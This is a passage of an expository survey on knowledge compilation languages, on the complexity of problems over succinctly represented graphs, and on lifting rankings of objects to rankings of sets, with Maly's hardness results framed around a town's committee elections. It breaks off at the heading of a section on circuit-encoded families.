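*Knowledge compilation* means translating a description once, possibly with a lot of computation, into a language in which many later questions can be answered quickly. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compared more than a dozen such languages, all restrictions of NNF. According to *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026), their map is still the standard reference.

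A language $L_1$ is *at least as succinct* as $L_2$ if there is a polynomial p such that every description α in $L_2$ has an equivalent description in $L_1$ of size at most p(|α|). Succinctness only requires this smaller description to exist, so simulation is a stronger condition because it also requires an algorithm that finds the description in polynomial time.

The languages that matter here are:

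- CNF, an AND of clauses, and DNF, an OR of terms, where a term is an AND of literals;
- DNNF, an NNF in which the inputs of every AND gate have no variables in common;
- d-DNNF, a DNNF in which no assignment makes two inputs of the same OR gate true;
- FBDD, a BDD that tests no variable twice on any path;
- OBDD, either with any variable order or with one order fixed for all descriptions;
- MODS, a list of all satisfying assignments, which amounts to the explicit representation of the family.

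The table shows which questions have polynomial-time algorithms when a membership encoding is in the given language. "No" means no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

| Language | Is the family non-empty? | Does it contain every set? | How many sets? | Are two families equal? | Is one contained in the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNF, BDD | no | no | no | no | no |
| CNF | no | yes | no | no | no |
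| DNF, DNNF | yes | no | no | no | no |
| d-DNNF, FBDD | yes | yes | yes | unknown | no |
| OBDD, any order | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| OBDD, fixed order | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| MODS | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The "unknown" entries are from 2002. Darwiche and Marquis noted that a randomized algorithm can compare two FBDDs or two d-DNNFs in polynomial time.

Non-emptiness is easy to decide for a DNNF because the parts below an AND gate share no variables, so assignments that satisfy them separately can be combined. One pass from the inputs to the output is therefore enough. In a general NNF, the two parts may be x and NOT x, which are each satisfiable alone but not together. Similarly, a path to "accept" in an unrestricted BDD may not correspond to any assignment, because it may follow the 1-branch at one test of $x_1$ and the 0-branch at a later one.

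Counting requires decisions, or some other way of keeping the cases disjoint, so that no set is counted twice. In the statute's diagram, node D accepts one of the two assignments to $x_4$. Node C accepts three assignments to $x_3$ and $x_4$, two with $x_3 = 0$ and one with $x_3 = 1$. Node B accepts three, all with $x_2 = 1$. Node A accepts six with $x_1 = 1$, because $x_2$ is then free, and three with $x_1 = 0$. Multiplying these nine assignments by the $2^{36}$ choices for the other candidates gives the 618,475,290,624 admissible committees.

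Languages with more fast answers tend to need longer descriptions. Darwiche and Marquis order them as follows, where < means "strictly more succinct than":

NNF < DNNF < d-DNNF < FBDD < OBDD < OBDD with a fixed order < MODS.

The proofs of the first two steps assume that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, meaning that allowing more alternations between "for every" and "there is" always yields harder problems.

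One family from Čepek and Glišić's paper separates several of these languages. Suppose the 40 candidates form 20 couples and exactly one member of each couple must serve. A CNF needs two clauses per couple, so 40 in total. A DNF needs $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ terms, because adding or removing any one candidate makes an admissible committee inadmissible, so every term must fix all 40 candidates.

An OBDD that tests the two members of each couple one after the other has 60 nodes. If it instead tests one member of every couple before any of their partners, it needs a separate node for each of the $2^{20}$ possible results of the first 20 tests. Finding the order that gives the smallest OBDD is NP-hard, according to Sawitzki's *The Complexity of Problems on Implicitly Represented Inputs* (2006).

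Some operations on families can be slow even when the representation answers questions about a family quickly. Nakamura, Nishino and Denzumi (2024), in *Single Family Algebra Operation on BDDs and ZDDs Leads To Exponential Blow-Up*, studied OBDDs and ZDDs, a variant for families of sets. The sizes of the two diagrams for the same family differ by at most a factor proportional to the number of objects. Computing the union or intersection of two families takes time proportional to the product of their diagrams' sizes. But extracting the maximal sets of a family, for example to find the maximal losing coalitions of a voting rule, can make the diagram exponentially larger, whatever the order of the objects. The same is true of the *join*, the family of all unions of a set from one family with a set from another, although Donald Knuth had claimed a polynomial bound for it.

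Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) added another language, tree decision diagrams, in *A canonical generalization of OBDD*. These diagrams split the variables along a tree instead of a line. They are more succinct than OBDDs, but each still has a unique smallest form, and two can still be combined quickly. Some gaps between languages are less than exponential. *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists a translation into FBDDs from DNNFs whose OR gates all have the selector form, with quasipolynomial growth of roughly $n^{\log n}$.

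### Formulas and decision diagrams keep the blow-up

The circuit in the Conversion Lemma contains many copies of the input circuit, and a later lookup may depend on the answers to earlier ones. In a formula, every digit of a new address would then need its own copies of the earlier lookups, and the copies would multiply. Formulas therefore need a more restricted kind of reduction.

A *quantifier-free reduction* defines the new graph from the old one by a fixed logical formula without "for every" or "there is". A vertex of the new graph is a tuple of old vertices, and the formula may refer to old edges, to equality, to the first and last vertex and to the next vertex in the numbering. For example, the reduction from independent set (finding k vertices with no edges between them) to clique joins u and v if u ≠ v and the old graph has no edge between them. If a propositional formula φ describes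 the old graph, then

$\lnot\varphi(u,v) \land (u \neq v)$

describes the new one. Since the logical formula has a fixed length, the new description contains a constant number of copies of φ and some comparisons of vertex numbers. Its size stays polynomial, so the versions of the two problems with formulas as inputs reduce to each other's targets just as they do with circuits. Combined with padding, this makes a problem NEXP-hard for formulas if it is NP-hard under quantifier-free reductions. Veith's *Languages represented by Boolean formulas* (1997) established that formulas, although more restricted than circuits, lead to the same exponential blow-up.

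The same conversion holds for OBDDs. In the version that Das and colleagues attribute to Veith, if A reduces to B by a quantifier-free reduction, then A with OBDD inputs reduces to B with OBDD inputs in polynomial time. The likely reason, judging by the map, is that OBDDs with one fixed order can be negated, and two of them combined by AND or OR, in polynomial time, and a quantifier-free reduction needs only a constant number of these steps. The copies also need a common order after the reduction rearranges the vertices. One remedy is to interleave the digits of the vertex numbers, testing the first digit of each, then the second digit of each, and so on. Sawitzki shows that, with this order, rearranging k vertices multiplies the width of the diagram by at most $3^k$, where the width is the largest number of nodes that test the same variable when no path skips a test.

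Feigenbaum, Kannan and colleagues (1999), in *The Complexity of Problems on Graphs Represented as OBDDs*, proved an exponential blow-up for most graph problems with such inputs. Two of their results are:

- GAP, the problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a path from s to t, is PSPACE-complete when an OBDD describes the graph.
- AGAP, the version of GAP in which some vertices need only one successor from which t is reachable and others need all of their successors to be of this kind, is EXP-complete.

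GAP is hard because computation is local. For a machine with polynomial memory, the vertices are its possible configurations, each consisting of the contents of its cells, its state and the position of its head. An edge leads from u to v if v is the configuration one step after u. An OBDD tests this by reading the cells of u and v side by side and checking each cell of v against the three cells of u around it. At any point it needs separate nodes only for the possible contents of the last few cells, so its width does not depend on the amount of memory. The machine accepts if there is a path from its starting configuration to the accepting one.

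According to *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Space Complexity of OBDD-Based Graph Algorithms*, connectivity, shortest paths and maximum flow are also PSPACE-hard for OBDDs of constant width. Keeping the width small therefore does not make these problems tractable, even though engineers successfully use OBDD-based algorithms to check hardware designs.

### Circuits of constant depth

An AC⁰ circuit has polynomial size and a constant number of layers of AND and OR gates, which may have any number of inputs. Arora, Steurer and Wigderson observed in 2009 that such circuits can compute the clauses in the proof that SUCCINCT SAT is hard. They concluded that, unless EXP = NEXP, no algorithm running in time polynomial in $2^n$ solves the standard NP-complete graph problems on graphs with $2^n$ vertices described by AC⁰ circuits.

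The clause circuits of Jahanjou and colleagues belong to the smaller class NC⁰, in which each output bit depends on a constant number of input bits. Let M be an algorithm that runs in time T on inputs (x, y), where x has n bits and T is at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for some ε > 0. They give an algorithm that turns x into an NC⁰ circuit D in time polynomial in n and log T. Given the number of a clause, D outputs its three variable numbers and three signs. The formula D describes has $T \cdot (\log T)^{O(1)}$ clauses and is satisfiable exactly when M accepts (x, y) for some y.

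One obstacle was that describing successive steps seems to require adding 1 to a number. Adding 1 to 0111 changes every digit, so the first digit of the result depends on all the others. Short counters avoid this by storing a carry next to each digit and moving each carry only one place per step. The counter then represents 4 as the binary digits 10 with a carry still to be added in the second place. Each new digit or carry depends on only two stored bits. For long numbers this would take too many extra bits, so the construction uses a network that places the records of successive steps in the same row, where they can be compared without addition.

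The theorem has a consequence for the list encoding. Let the position of a bit in the list of clauses consist of a clause number i and an offset r within the clause, and let $D_r(i)$ be output bit r of D. The bit at this position is the OR, over all possible offsets q, of

(r = q) AND $D_q(i)$.

For a fixed q, the comparison r = q is a single term. $D_q$ depends on a constant number of digits, so it has a DNF of constant size, and the whole expression is a DNF of polynomial size. A similar argument gives a CNF. An OBDD can first test the digits of r and then the few digits of i that matter. For example, if a clause takes 603 bits and each bit depends on five digits of i, fewer than 20,000 nodes are enough for a formula with $2^{200}$ clauses. Deciding whether a formula in this list form is satisfiable is therefore NEXP-complete even if the list circuit is a DNF, a CNF or an OBDD. By contrast,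 non-emptiness is easy to decide for a DNF or an OBDD.

### CNF and DNF descriptions of graphs

Das and colleagues used CNF and DNF formulas to test adjacency, with the numbers of two vertices as the input. A term of a DNF then restricts some digits of the first vertex and some digits of the second. It joins every vertex that satisfies the first part to every vertex that satisfies the second, which is a pattern that graph theorists call a *biclique*. A DNF with m terms describes a union of m bicliques, while each clause of a CNF removes a biclique from the complete graph. They proved the following:

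| Problem | CNF describes the input | DNF describes the input |
|---|---|---|
| Dominating set | NEXP-complete | PP-complete |
| Satisfiability of a CNF formula | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Path from s to t | PSPACE-complete | NL-complete |
| Longest induced path | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| k-colorability | in NEXP | in Σ₂ᵖ |

NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve with logarithmic memory, and the path problem is NL-complete even when the graph is written out. A *dominating set* is a set of at most k vertices such that every other vertex is joined to at least one of them. An *induced path* is a path whose vertices have no edges between them except those of the path. In the second row, the formula is the input to the satisfiability problem, and the CNF or DNF that describes it tests whether a given literal occurs in a given clause.

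An induced path can use at most two edges of any biclique, and these must be consecutive, since otherwise the biclique would add another edge between the path's vertices. With m terms, the path therefore has at most 3m vertices, even if the graph has $2^{100}$ vertices. The path itself is a short proof, so the problem is in NP. For dominating sets, one vertex from each side of each biclique, at most 2m in total, dominates every vertex that has an edge. The set must also include every isolated vertex, and counting these raises the problem's complexity to PP.

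These examples rule out a Conversion Lemma for adjacency tests in DNF, because satisfiability, dominating set and longest induced path are all NP-complete under very local reductions. The map shows that DNF lacks polynomial-size negation in general, so even the reduction from independent set to clique can turn a short DNF into an exponentially long one. CNF has the same defect. Negating a CNF gives a DNF for the complement graph, so finding a long induced path in the complement is in NP when a CNF describes the graph.

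*Graph isomorphism* is the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same up to renaming vertices. Das and colleagues proved that its circuit, CNF and DNF versions reduce to each other in polynomial time and are all PSPACE-hard. Their reduction from circuits to CNFs adds vertices whose numbers record the value of every gate, so the CNF only has to check each gate separately. The OBDD version is also PSPACE-hard and reduces to the others, but Das and colleagues left open whether it is easier.

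The satisfiability row of the table is consistent with the NEXP-completeness of satisfiability for lists in DNF, because the DNFs compute different things. When a DNF tests whether a literal occurs in a clause, all literals that match a term occur together in the same clause. If each clause has three literals, a term can match at most three, so m terms match at most 3m literals and the formula has few variables. A list DNF computes each digit of a variable's number separately, and a few terms per digit are enough to specify exponentially many variables.

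## Ranking sets of objects, 1984 to 2022

The town's voters can each rank 40 candidates, but not all the committees that the statute allows. *Order lifting* means deriving a ranking of sets from a ranking of the objects in them. Given a ground set of objects, a family of its non-empty subsets and a ranking of the objects without ties, the goal is to rank the subsets in the family so that certain axioms hold. Some families have no such ranking, and Maly asks how hard it is to recognize these families.

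The axioms are older than the complexity results. Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set …*, start from elections that can end in a tie, where voters can compare the possible outcomes only by comparing sets of tied candidates.

### What a set stands for

On the *conjunctive* reading of a set, the agent receives all its members, as an heir receives a bundle of goods. On the *disjunctive* reading, the agent ends up with one member and doesn't know which, as when somebody else breaks a tie. Endriss (2020), in *Set Preferences*, mentions further readings, such as a set from which the agent may choose.

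Whether adding a poor object makes a set worse depends on how the set is read. An heir who gets a house is no worse off for also getting a bicycle, but a voter who faces a tie between two good candidates is worse off if a bad one joins the tie. Adding up the members' values fits the heir's case, and averaging them fits the voter's.

### The axioms

Number the objects so that a higher number is better. Write A ≺ B if B is better than A, A ≼ B if B is at least as good as A, and A ~ B if they are equally good. Maly works with four axioms:

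- *Dominance*: if x is better than every member of A, then A ≺ A ∪ {x}. If x is worse than every member of A, then A ∪ {x} ≺ A.
- *Independence*: if A ≺ B and x is in neither set, then A ∪ {x} ≼ B ∪ {x}.
- *Strict independence*: under the same conditions, A ∪ {x} ≺ B ∪ {x}.
- The *extension rule*: if y is better than x, then {x} ≺ {y}.

An axiom applies only where all the sets it refers to belong to the family. One of Maly's examples is the family {2}, {4}, {2,4}, {3,4}, {1,4}, {1,2,4}:

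| Axiom | What it requires here |
|---|---|
| Dominance | {2} ≺ {2,4} ≺ {4}, {3,4} ≺ {4}, {1,4} ≺ {4}, {1,2,4} ≺ {2,4} |
| Independence | {1,2,4} ≼ {1,4}, because {2,4} ≺ {4} |
| Strict independence | {1,2,4} ≺ {1,4}, for the same reason |
| Extension rule | {2} ≺ {4} |

These requirements leave some freedom. Both of the following rankings meet all of them:

- {2} ≺ {1,2,4} ≺ {1,4} ≺ {2,4} ≺ {3,4} ≺ {4}
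- {1,2,4} ≺ {2} ≺ {2,4} ≺ {3,4} ≺ {1,4} ≺ {4}

Dominance fits the disjunctive reading and independence the conjunctive one, so it is not surprising that familiar rules satisfy one and violate the other:

| Rule for comparing sets | Dominance | Independence | Ranks every pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of positive values | no | yes, also strict | yes |
| Average value | yes | no | yes |
| Better best member, then better worst member | yes | no | yes |
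| At least as good a best member and at least as good a worst member | yes | yes, but not strict | no |

Averaging fails independence. For example, if objects are worth 0, 1, 6 and 9, the set {1, 9} has average 5 and ranks below {6}. Adding the object worth 0 to both sets changes the averages to 3⅓ and 3, which reverses the order. The rule in the third row also fails independence, because it ranks {2} below {1,3} but ranks {1,3,4} below {2,4} when 4 is added to both.

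One might still want both axioms in some situations. Maly's main example is choice under complete uncertainty, where an agent knows the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. Another is a committee whose members have unpredictable influence.

### Two impossibility theorems

Barberà and Pattanaik (1984), in *Extending an order on a set to the power set*, proved that dominance and strict independence are incompatible if the family contains all non-empty subsets of three or more objects. Maly and Woltran (2017), in *Ranking Specific Sets of Objects*, give a proof in four lines:

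1. {1} ≺ {1,2}, by dominance.
2. {1,3} ≺ {1,2,3}, by strict independence, adding 3 to both sides of line 1.
3. {2,3} ≺ {3}, by dominance.
4. {1,2,3} ≺ {1,3}, by strict independence, adding 1 to both sides of line 3.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. The proof doesn't assume that the ranking is complete or transitive, so no binary relation satisfies both axioms. The proof uses dominance only where the smaller set has a single member.

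With plain independence, lines 2 and 4 become weak preferences, which together give a tie, {1,3} ~ {1,2,3}, but not a contradiction. However, Kannai and Peleg had shown that no complete and transitive ranking of all non-empty subsets of six or more objects satisfies both dominance and plain independence.

Their proof first generalizes the tie by showing that every set must be exactly as good as the pair of its worst and best members. For {1,2,3,4}, dominance gives {1} ≺ {1,2} ≺ {1,2,3}, and adding 4 to the first and last of these sets gives {1,4} ≼ {1,2,3,4}. Dominance also gives {2,3,4} ≺ {3,4} ≺ {4}, and adding 1 to the first and last gives {1,2,3,4} ≼ {1,4}. The same argument works for any set with at least three members.

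The two axioms force a tie between {1,3,4} and {1,2,4} because both sets are as good as {1,4}. This is strange, since 3 is better than 2 and one would expect {1,3,4} to be better. The comparison is one of Endriss's test questions, with numbers in place of his letters. Barbera, Barrett and Pattanaik found in *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives* that two "fairly mild" axioms have the same restrictive consequence.

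With six objects, the ranking must compare {4} with {2,5}, and either answer leads to a contradiction:

- Suppose {2,5} ≺ {4}. Adding 1 gives {1,2,5} ≼ {1,4}. Since only the worst and best members matter, {1,2,3,4,5} ≼ {1,2,3,4}. But adding 5 to {1,2,3,4} must improve it.
- Suppose {4} ≼ {2,5}. Since {3} ≺ {4}, also {3} ≺ {2,5}. Adding 6 gives {3,6} ≼ {2,5,6}, and so {3,4,5,6} ≼ {2,3,4,5,6}. But adding 2 to {3,4,5,6} must make it worse.

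The last rule in the table above avoids the contradiction because it does not compare {4} with {2,5}. Six is the smallest number of objects that can produce the contradiction, because a suitable ranking always exists for up to five, a 1988 result by Bandyopadhyay that Maly cites.

Weakening dominance is another way to avoid the impossibility. *Extending an order on a set to the power set* also proves that, on any finite ground set, plain independence is compatible with an axiom that ranks A above B only if every member of A is at least as good as every member of B and at least one comparison is strict.

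### Leaving out one set

Both theorems assume that the family contains every non-empty subset, but families of admissible committees rarely do. Maly and Woltran consider workers who rank tasks and cannot do all three at once. Without {1,2,3}, lines 2 and 4 of the short proof no longer apply, and dominance and strict independence become compatible.

For three objects, one can check every way of leaving out a single set:

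| Set left out | A ranking that satisfies dominance and strict independence |
|---|---|
| {1} | {1,2} ≺ {2} ≺ {1,2,3} ≺ {1,3} ≺ {2,3} ≺ {3} |
| {2} | none |
| {3} | {1} ≺ {1,2} ≺ {1,3} ≺ {1,2,3} ≺ {2} ≺ {2,3} |
| {1,2} | {1} ≺ {1,2,3} ≺ {1,3} ≺ {2} ≺ {2,3} ≺ {3} |
| {1,3} | {1} ≺ {1,2} ≺ {1,2,3} ≺ {2} ≺ {2,3} ≺ {3} |
| {2,3} | {1} ≺ {1,2} ≺ {2} ≺ {1,3} ≺ {1,2,3} ≺ {3} |
| {1,2,3} | {1} ≺ {1,2} ≺ {2} ≺ {1,3} ≺ {2,3} ≺ {3} |

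Leaving out {2} does not help because the four-line proof never uses it.

Which sets are ranked also matters for six objects. No step of Kannai and Peleg's proof uses a set that contains both 1 and 6, so leaving out any one of the 16 such sets does not remove the incompatibility. Leaving out {1,2} is enough to make dominance, independence and the extension rule compatible. The proof can then no longer use the chain {1} ≺ {1,2} ≺ {1,2,3}. Leaving out {5,6} also works, because reversing both the ranking of the objects and the ranking of the sets preserves all four axioms.

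A ranking that satisfies the axioms on a family also satisfies them on every subfamily, so removing sets never makes the axioms harder to satisfy. If all committees must have exactly k members, for example, A and A ∪ {x} can't both be admissible, so dominance and independence never apply. Any ranking of the committees then satisfies both axioms, which avoids the impossibility but gives a voter no guidance.

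### Given ranking, every ranking, some ranking

The table depends on which object is ranked in the middle, and voters disagree about that. *Lifting Preferences over Alternatives to Preferences over Sets of Alternatives* (Maly 2020) gives an example in which a committee drawn from the candidates a, b and c must contain a or b, much like the town's rule about accountants. This forbids only one non-empty committee, {c}. A voter who ranks c best has a suitable ranking of the committees (see the row for {3} in the table), but a voter with the ranking a < c < b has none, because {c} is then the middle singleton.

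Maly therefore distinguishes three properties of a family, each relative to a chosen set of axioms:

- It is *orderable for a given ranking* of the objects if some ranking of the family satisfies the axioms for that ranking.
- It is *strongly orderable* if this holds for every ranking of the objects.
- It is *weakly orderable* if it holds for at least one.

For the family of all non-empty subsets, the three properties coincide, since renaming the objects doesn't change the family. For other families they can differ. The family of committees that must contain a or b is weakly but not strongly orderable for dominance and strict independence. If plain independence replaces strict independence, the family is strongly orderable, because there are fewer than six candidates. If the statute instead forbade only the committee {a,b}, the family would be strongly orderable even for strict independence,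 because the missing set is a pair whatever the voter's ranking, and every pair in the table has a solution.

A voting procedure needs strong orderability, because the town has to fix its method before it collects the ballots and cannot tell a voter afterwards that the method doesn't work for her ranking of the candidates. It also cannot check the rankings one by one, since 40 candidates can be ranked in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. Weak orderability is useful when collecting preferences, because if a family isn't even weakly orderable, the system can ask for more than a ranking of the objects from the start.

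The complexity of the given-ranking problem doesn't determine that of the strong one, because a question that is hard for one ranking might be easy when asked about all rankings at once. As Maly notes, deciding whether a given formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, but deciding whether all formulas over some set of variables are satisfiable is trivial.

### A formula as a family of sets

Maly proves hardness by turning a 3-SAT formula into an explicit family and a *critical* ranking of its objects, so that the formula is satisfiable exactly when the family is orderable for that ranking. The easiest case to begin with is dominance and strict independence, with no ties in the ranking of the family.

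For each variable $x_i$ the family contains two sets, $X_i^t$ and $X_i^f$. A ranking of the family makes $x_i$ true if $X_i^f ≺ X_i^t$ and false if $X_i^t ≺ X_i^f$. Since the ranking is complete and has no ties, it assigns exactly one truth value to every variable.

The sets for the variables share a large middle block of objects, and each has its own worst and best object. In the critical ranking, one of any two such sets has both the lower worst object and the higher best object. The axioms alone do not determine which of the two sets ranks higher, but adding suitable helper sets can force either order.

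Maly's small example uses {3} and {2,3,4}. To force {3} ≺ {2,3,4}, add the helper sets {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} and {1,2,3,4}. Suppose the ranking had {2,3,4} ≺ {3}. Then:

1. {1,2,3,4} ≺ {1,3}, by strict independence, adding 1 to both sides.
2. {1} ≺ {1,2}, by dominance, and so {1,3} ≺ {1,2,3}, adding 3.
3. {1,2,3} ≺ {1,2,3,4}, by dominance.

Lines 2 and 3 together put {1,3} below {1,2,3,4}, which contradicts line 1. So {3} ≺ {2,3,4} in every ranking that satisfies the axioms, and there is such a ranking:

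{1} ≺ {1,2} ≺ {1,3} ≺ {1,2,3} ≺ {3} ≺ {1,2,3,4} ≺ {2,3,4}.

Adding 1 gives both sets the same worst member, so the comparison depends on their best members, and 4 is better than 3. Adding 5 instead, with the helper sets {5}, {4,5}, {3,5}, {3,4,5} and {2,3,4,5}, gives both sets the same best member. The comparison then depends on their worst members, which forces the opposite preference, {2,3,4} ≺ {3}.

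### A cycle for every failed clause

Take the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". Maly adds helper sets that force

$X_1^f ≺ X_2^f$ and $X_2^t ≺ X_1^t$.

Only one assignment makes the clause false, namely $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true. In a ranking that encodes it, $X_1^t ≺ X_1^f$ and $X_2^f ≺ X_2^t$, and the four preferences form a cycle:

$X_1^f ≺ X_2^f ≺ X_2^t ≺ X_1^t ≺ X_1^f$.

The other three assignments leave room for a ranking:

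| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Clause | Ranking of the four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | $X_1^f ≺ X_2^f ≺ X_2^t ≺ X_1^t$ |
| true | false | true | $X_1^f ≺ X_2^t ≺ X_2^f ≺ X_1^t$ |
| false | false | true | $X_2^t ≺ X_1^t ≺ X_1^f ≺ X_2^f$ |
| false | true | false | none, because of the cycle |

A clause with three variables works the same way, with three forced preferences and a cycle through six sets.

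Preferences forced by different clauses could conflict. Suppose the formula also contains the clause "$x_2$ or not $x_1$". The same method would force $X_2^f ≺ X_1^f$, while the first clause forces $X_1^f ≺ X_2^f$, even though making both variables true satisfies the formula. Maly avoids this by giving every clause its own copies of the sets. Each place in a clause has its own object y in the middle block, and the copies for that place are $X_i^t$ and $X_i^f$ without y. The copies have the same order as the originals, since otherwise adding y to both would reverse the originals' order. The forced preferences apply only to the copies, and copies for different clauses lack different objects, so one clause's preferences do not carry over to another's.

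To force A ≺ B between two copies, the general construction uses a singleton {z} as an intermediate step, where z is an object in both sets:

1. Take an object "top" that is better than everything in A. Start from A without z but with top, and remove the worst object again and again until only {top} is left. By dominance every removal is an improvement, so the first set in the chain is worse than {top}.
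2. Add z to both ends. By strict independence, A ∪ {top} ≺ {z, top}.
3. Hence A ≺ {z}, since the opposite preference would, after adding top, contradict step 2.
4. A mirror-image chain with an object "bottom", worse than everything in B, gives {z} ≺ B.

The chains have as many sets as A and B have members, so the whole family has polynomial size. Maly's construction turns a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three different variables each into a family of 5,775,800 sets over 5,202 objects.

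If the formula is unsatisfiable, every ranking of the family contains a cycle, so the family is not orderable for the critical ranking. If the formula is satisfiable, Maly constructs a suitable ranking of the family for every ranking of the objects, including the critical one. The reduction therefore proves that both the given-ranking problem and the strong problem are NP-hard.

The axioms are symmetric, so reversing the ranking of the objects also reverses every forced preference. This complicates the encoding, because a formula that is true under an assignment may be false under the opposite one. Maly adds two objects, $v_1$ and $v_2$, whose order determines whether $X_i^f ≺ X_i^t$ stands for true or for false. A ranking and its reverse then encode the same assignment.

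### From NP to the second level

A family of sets is strongly orderable if, for every ranking of the objects, there is a ranking of the sets that satisfies the axioms. When the family is listed explicitly, both rankings have polynomial size and the axioms can be checked in polynomial time, so the problem is in Π₂ᵖ. Maly proves that it is Π₂ᵖ-hard by a reduction from Π₂-SAT, where the w-variables are universally quantified and the v-variables are existentially quantified.

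The v-variables work as before, through the ranking of the sets. The ranking of the *objects* has to fix the w-variables. For each w there are two new objects, $w^t$ and $w^f$, and the family contains {$w^t$}, {$w^f$} and {$w^t$, $w^f$}. If a voter ranks $w^t$ below $w^f$, dominance gives {$w^t$} ≺ {$w^t$, $w^f$} ≺ {$w^f$}. Helper sets force

$X^t ≺ \{w^t\}$ and $\{w^f\} ≺ X^f$

for one pair of copies of the sets that encode w. It follows that $X^t ≺ X^f$, so w is false. A second pair of copies, with t and f exchanged, makes w true if the voter ranks $w^f$ below $w^t$.

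Every assignment to the w-variables corresponds to some ranking of the objects, and the family is orderable for that ranking exactly when some choice of values for the v-variables completes the assignment. Strong orderability is therefore Π₂ᵖ-complete.

### Ties and plain independence

The construction has relied on rankings without ties. If $X_i^t$ ~ $X_i^f$ were possible, the ranking would assign no truth value to $x_i$. Maly rules this out with four more sets A, B, C and D for each variable, adapting an idea of Maly and Woltran. Helper sets force

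A ≺ $X^f$ ≺ C and D ≺ $X^t$ ≺ B.

If $X^t$ and $X^f$ were tied, then A ≺ B and D ≺ C would both hold. Let A′ and B′ be A and B without some shared object r, and let C′ and D′ be C and D without another shared object s. Then A′ ≼ B′ and D′ ≼ C′, since the opposite strict preferences would contradict A ≺ B and D ≺ C. Further helper sets force B′ ≺ D′ and C′ ≺ A′, which completes a cycle:

A′ ≼ B′ ≺ D′ ≼ C′ ≺ A′.

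If $X^t$ and $X^f$ are not tied, only one of the preferences A ≺ B and D ≺ C has to hold, so the cycle need not close.

Step 3 of the forcing recipe now yields only the weak preference A ≼ {z}. Replacing z by two objects, one better than the other, restores a strict preference, because dominance puts one singleton strictly below the other. For plain independence, one more helper set allows dominance to be applied where the chain would otherwise stop being strict. All the hardness results therefore hold for plain independence as well.

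### Rankings that leave pairs undecided

Much of the difficulty comes from having to decide every pair. A *partial order* may leave two sets incomparable, and then the two sets for a variable need not encode any truth value. For a given ranking of the objects, Maly and Woltran decide in polynomial time whether some partial order satisfies dominance and strict independence:

1. Record every preference that dominance requires.
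2. Add every preference that follows by transitivity.
3. Look for a recorded preference A ≺ B such that strict independence requires A ∪ {x} ≺ B ∪ {x}, and record that too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears.

With $n$ sets there are at most $n^2$ ordered pairs, so the procedure stops after at most $n^2$ rounds. If some set ends up below itself, no partial order satisfies the axioms, because the axioms force every recorded preference. Otherwise the recorded preferences form the smallest partial order that satisfies the axioms.

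Maly and Woltran's example uses the family {3}, {4}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,3,4}. Dominance gives {1,2,3} ≺ {2,3} ≺ {3}, {1,3} ≺ {3}, {1,3} ≺ {1,3,4} and {1,4} ≺ {4}. Strict independence adds {1,2,3} ≺ {1,3}, because {2,3} ≺ {3}. Neither condition determines the order of {3} and {4}, because {3,4} is not in the family. The extension rule follows from dominance when all subsets are present, but here it has to be a separate requirement.

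Strong orderability remains hard for partial orders, but less so. It is in coNP, because a ranking of the objects for which the procedure finds a cycle is a short proof that the answer is no. Maly shows that it is coNP-complete by a reduction from TAUT, the problem of deciding whether a DNF is true under every assignment. The ranking of the objects now encodes the assignment directly, as it does for the w-variables. The family contains a chain of preferences that starts and ends at the same set {u, v} and has one link for each term of the DNF, present only if the assignment makes that term false. The chain therefore forms a cycle exactly when the assignment makes every term false, and such an assignment exists exactly when the DNF is not a tautology.

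If ties and undecided pairs are both allowed, every family has a ranking that satisfies dominance, plain independence and the extension rule. One such ranking compares sets by their best and worst members, as in the last rule of the earlier table.

### The results for explicit families

For dominance with strict independence, the family being written out set by set, the results are:

| Problem | Partial order on the sets | Complete ranking of the sets |
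|---|---|---|
| Orderable for a given ranking | in P | NP-complete |
| Strongly orderable | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Weakly orderable | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The two given-ranking results date from 2017, the strong orderability results from Maly's 2020 paper, and the weak orderability results from the 2022 version. The results in the right-hand column are the same whether or not the ranking may contain ties, and adding the extension rule changes nothing in either column. With plain independence, the given-ranking and strong problems have the same complexity for complete rankings, while weak orderability for complete rankings is open. Maly announces NP-completeness for both versions of independence in the abstract, but the proofs cover only the strict one.

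For the given-ranking problem, Maly and Woltran used a different reduction, from *betweenness*. This is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether one can arrange some items in a line so that, in each of several given triples, the second item lies between the other two. The reduction turns each item into a set and adds helper sets that create a cycle if the second item of a triple ranks above both of the others or below both. Maly's proof for weak orderability also starts from betweenness.

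The problem's complexity stays the same under a stronger form of dominance. Ordinary dominance can be weak on a family with gaps. For example, it does not imply {1} ≺ {1,2,3} if {1,2} is missing. Maly and Woltran therefore proposed *maximal dominance*, under which A ≺ B whenever B's best and worst members are both at least as good as A's and at least one of them is better. Maly later proved that, with strict independence and a given ranking, the problem is NP-hard for every axiom that implies dominance and follows from maximal dominance.

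The Π₂ᵖ-completeness also implies that, even for families known to be strongly orderable, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute a suitable ranking of the sets for each voter unless coNP equals Π₂ᵖ. Complexity theorists generally do not believe that the two are equal. If such an algorithm existed, any family that is not strongly orderable would have a short proof of this, namely a ranking of the objects for which the algorithm's output violates the axioms. Strong orderability would then be in coNP, and coNP would equal Π₂ᵖ.

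In 2020 Maly concluded that this limits the use of complete lifted rankings in elections, because voters may want to reproduce the lifting themselves. He considers partial orders more promising. The procedure above computes them in polynomial time, and some voting rules accept them as ballots. Someone still has to check that the family is strongly orderable, which is coNP-complete, but only once and usually without time pressure. This assumes that the family is small enough to write out, and the town's family is too large for that.

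## Ranking the sets of a circuit-encoded family, since 2020

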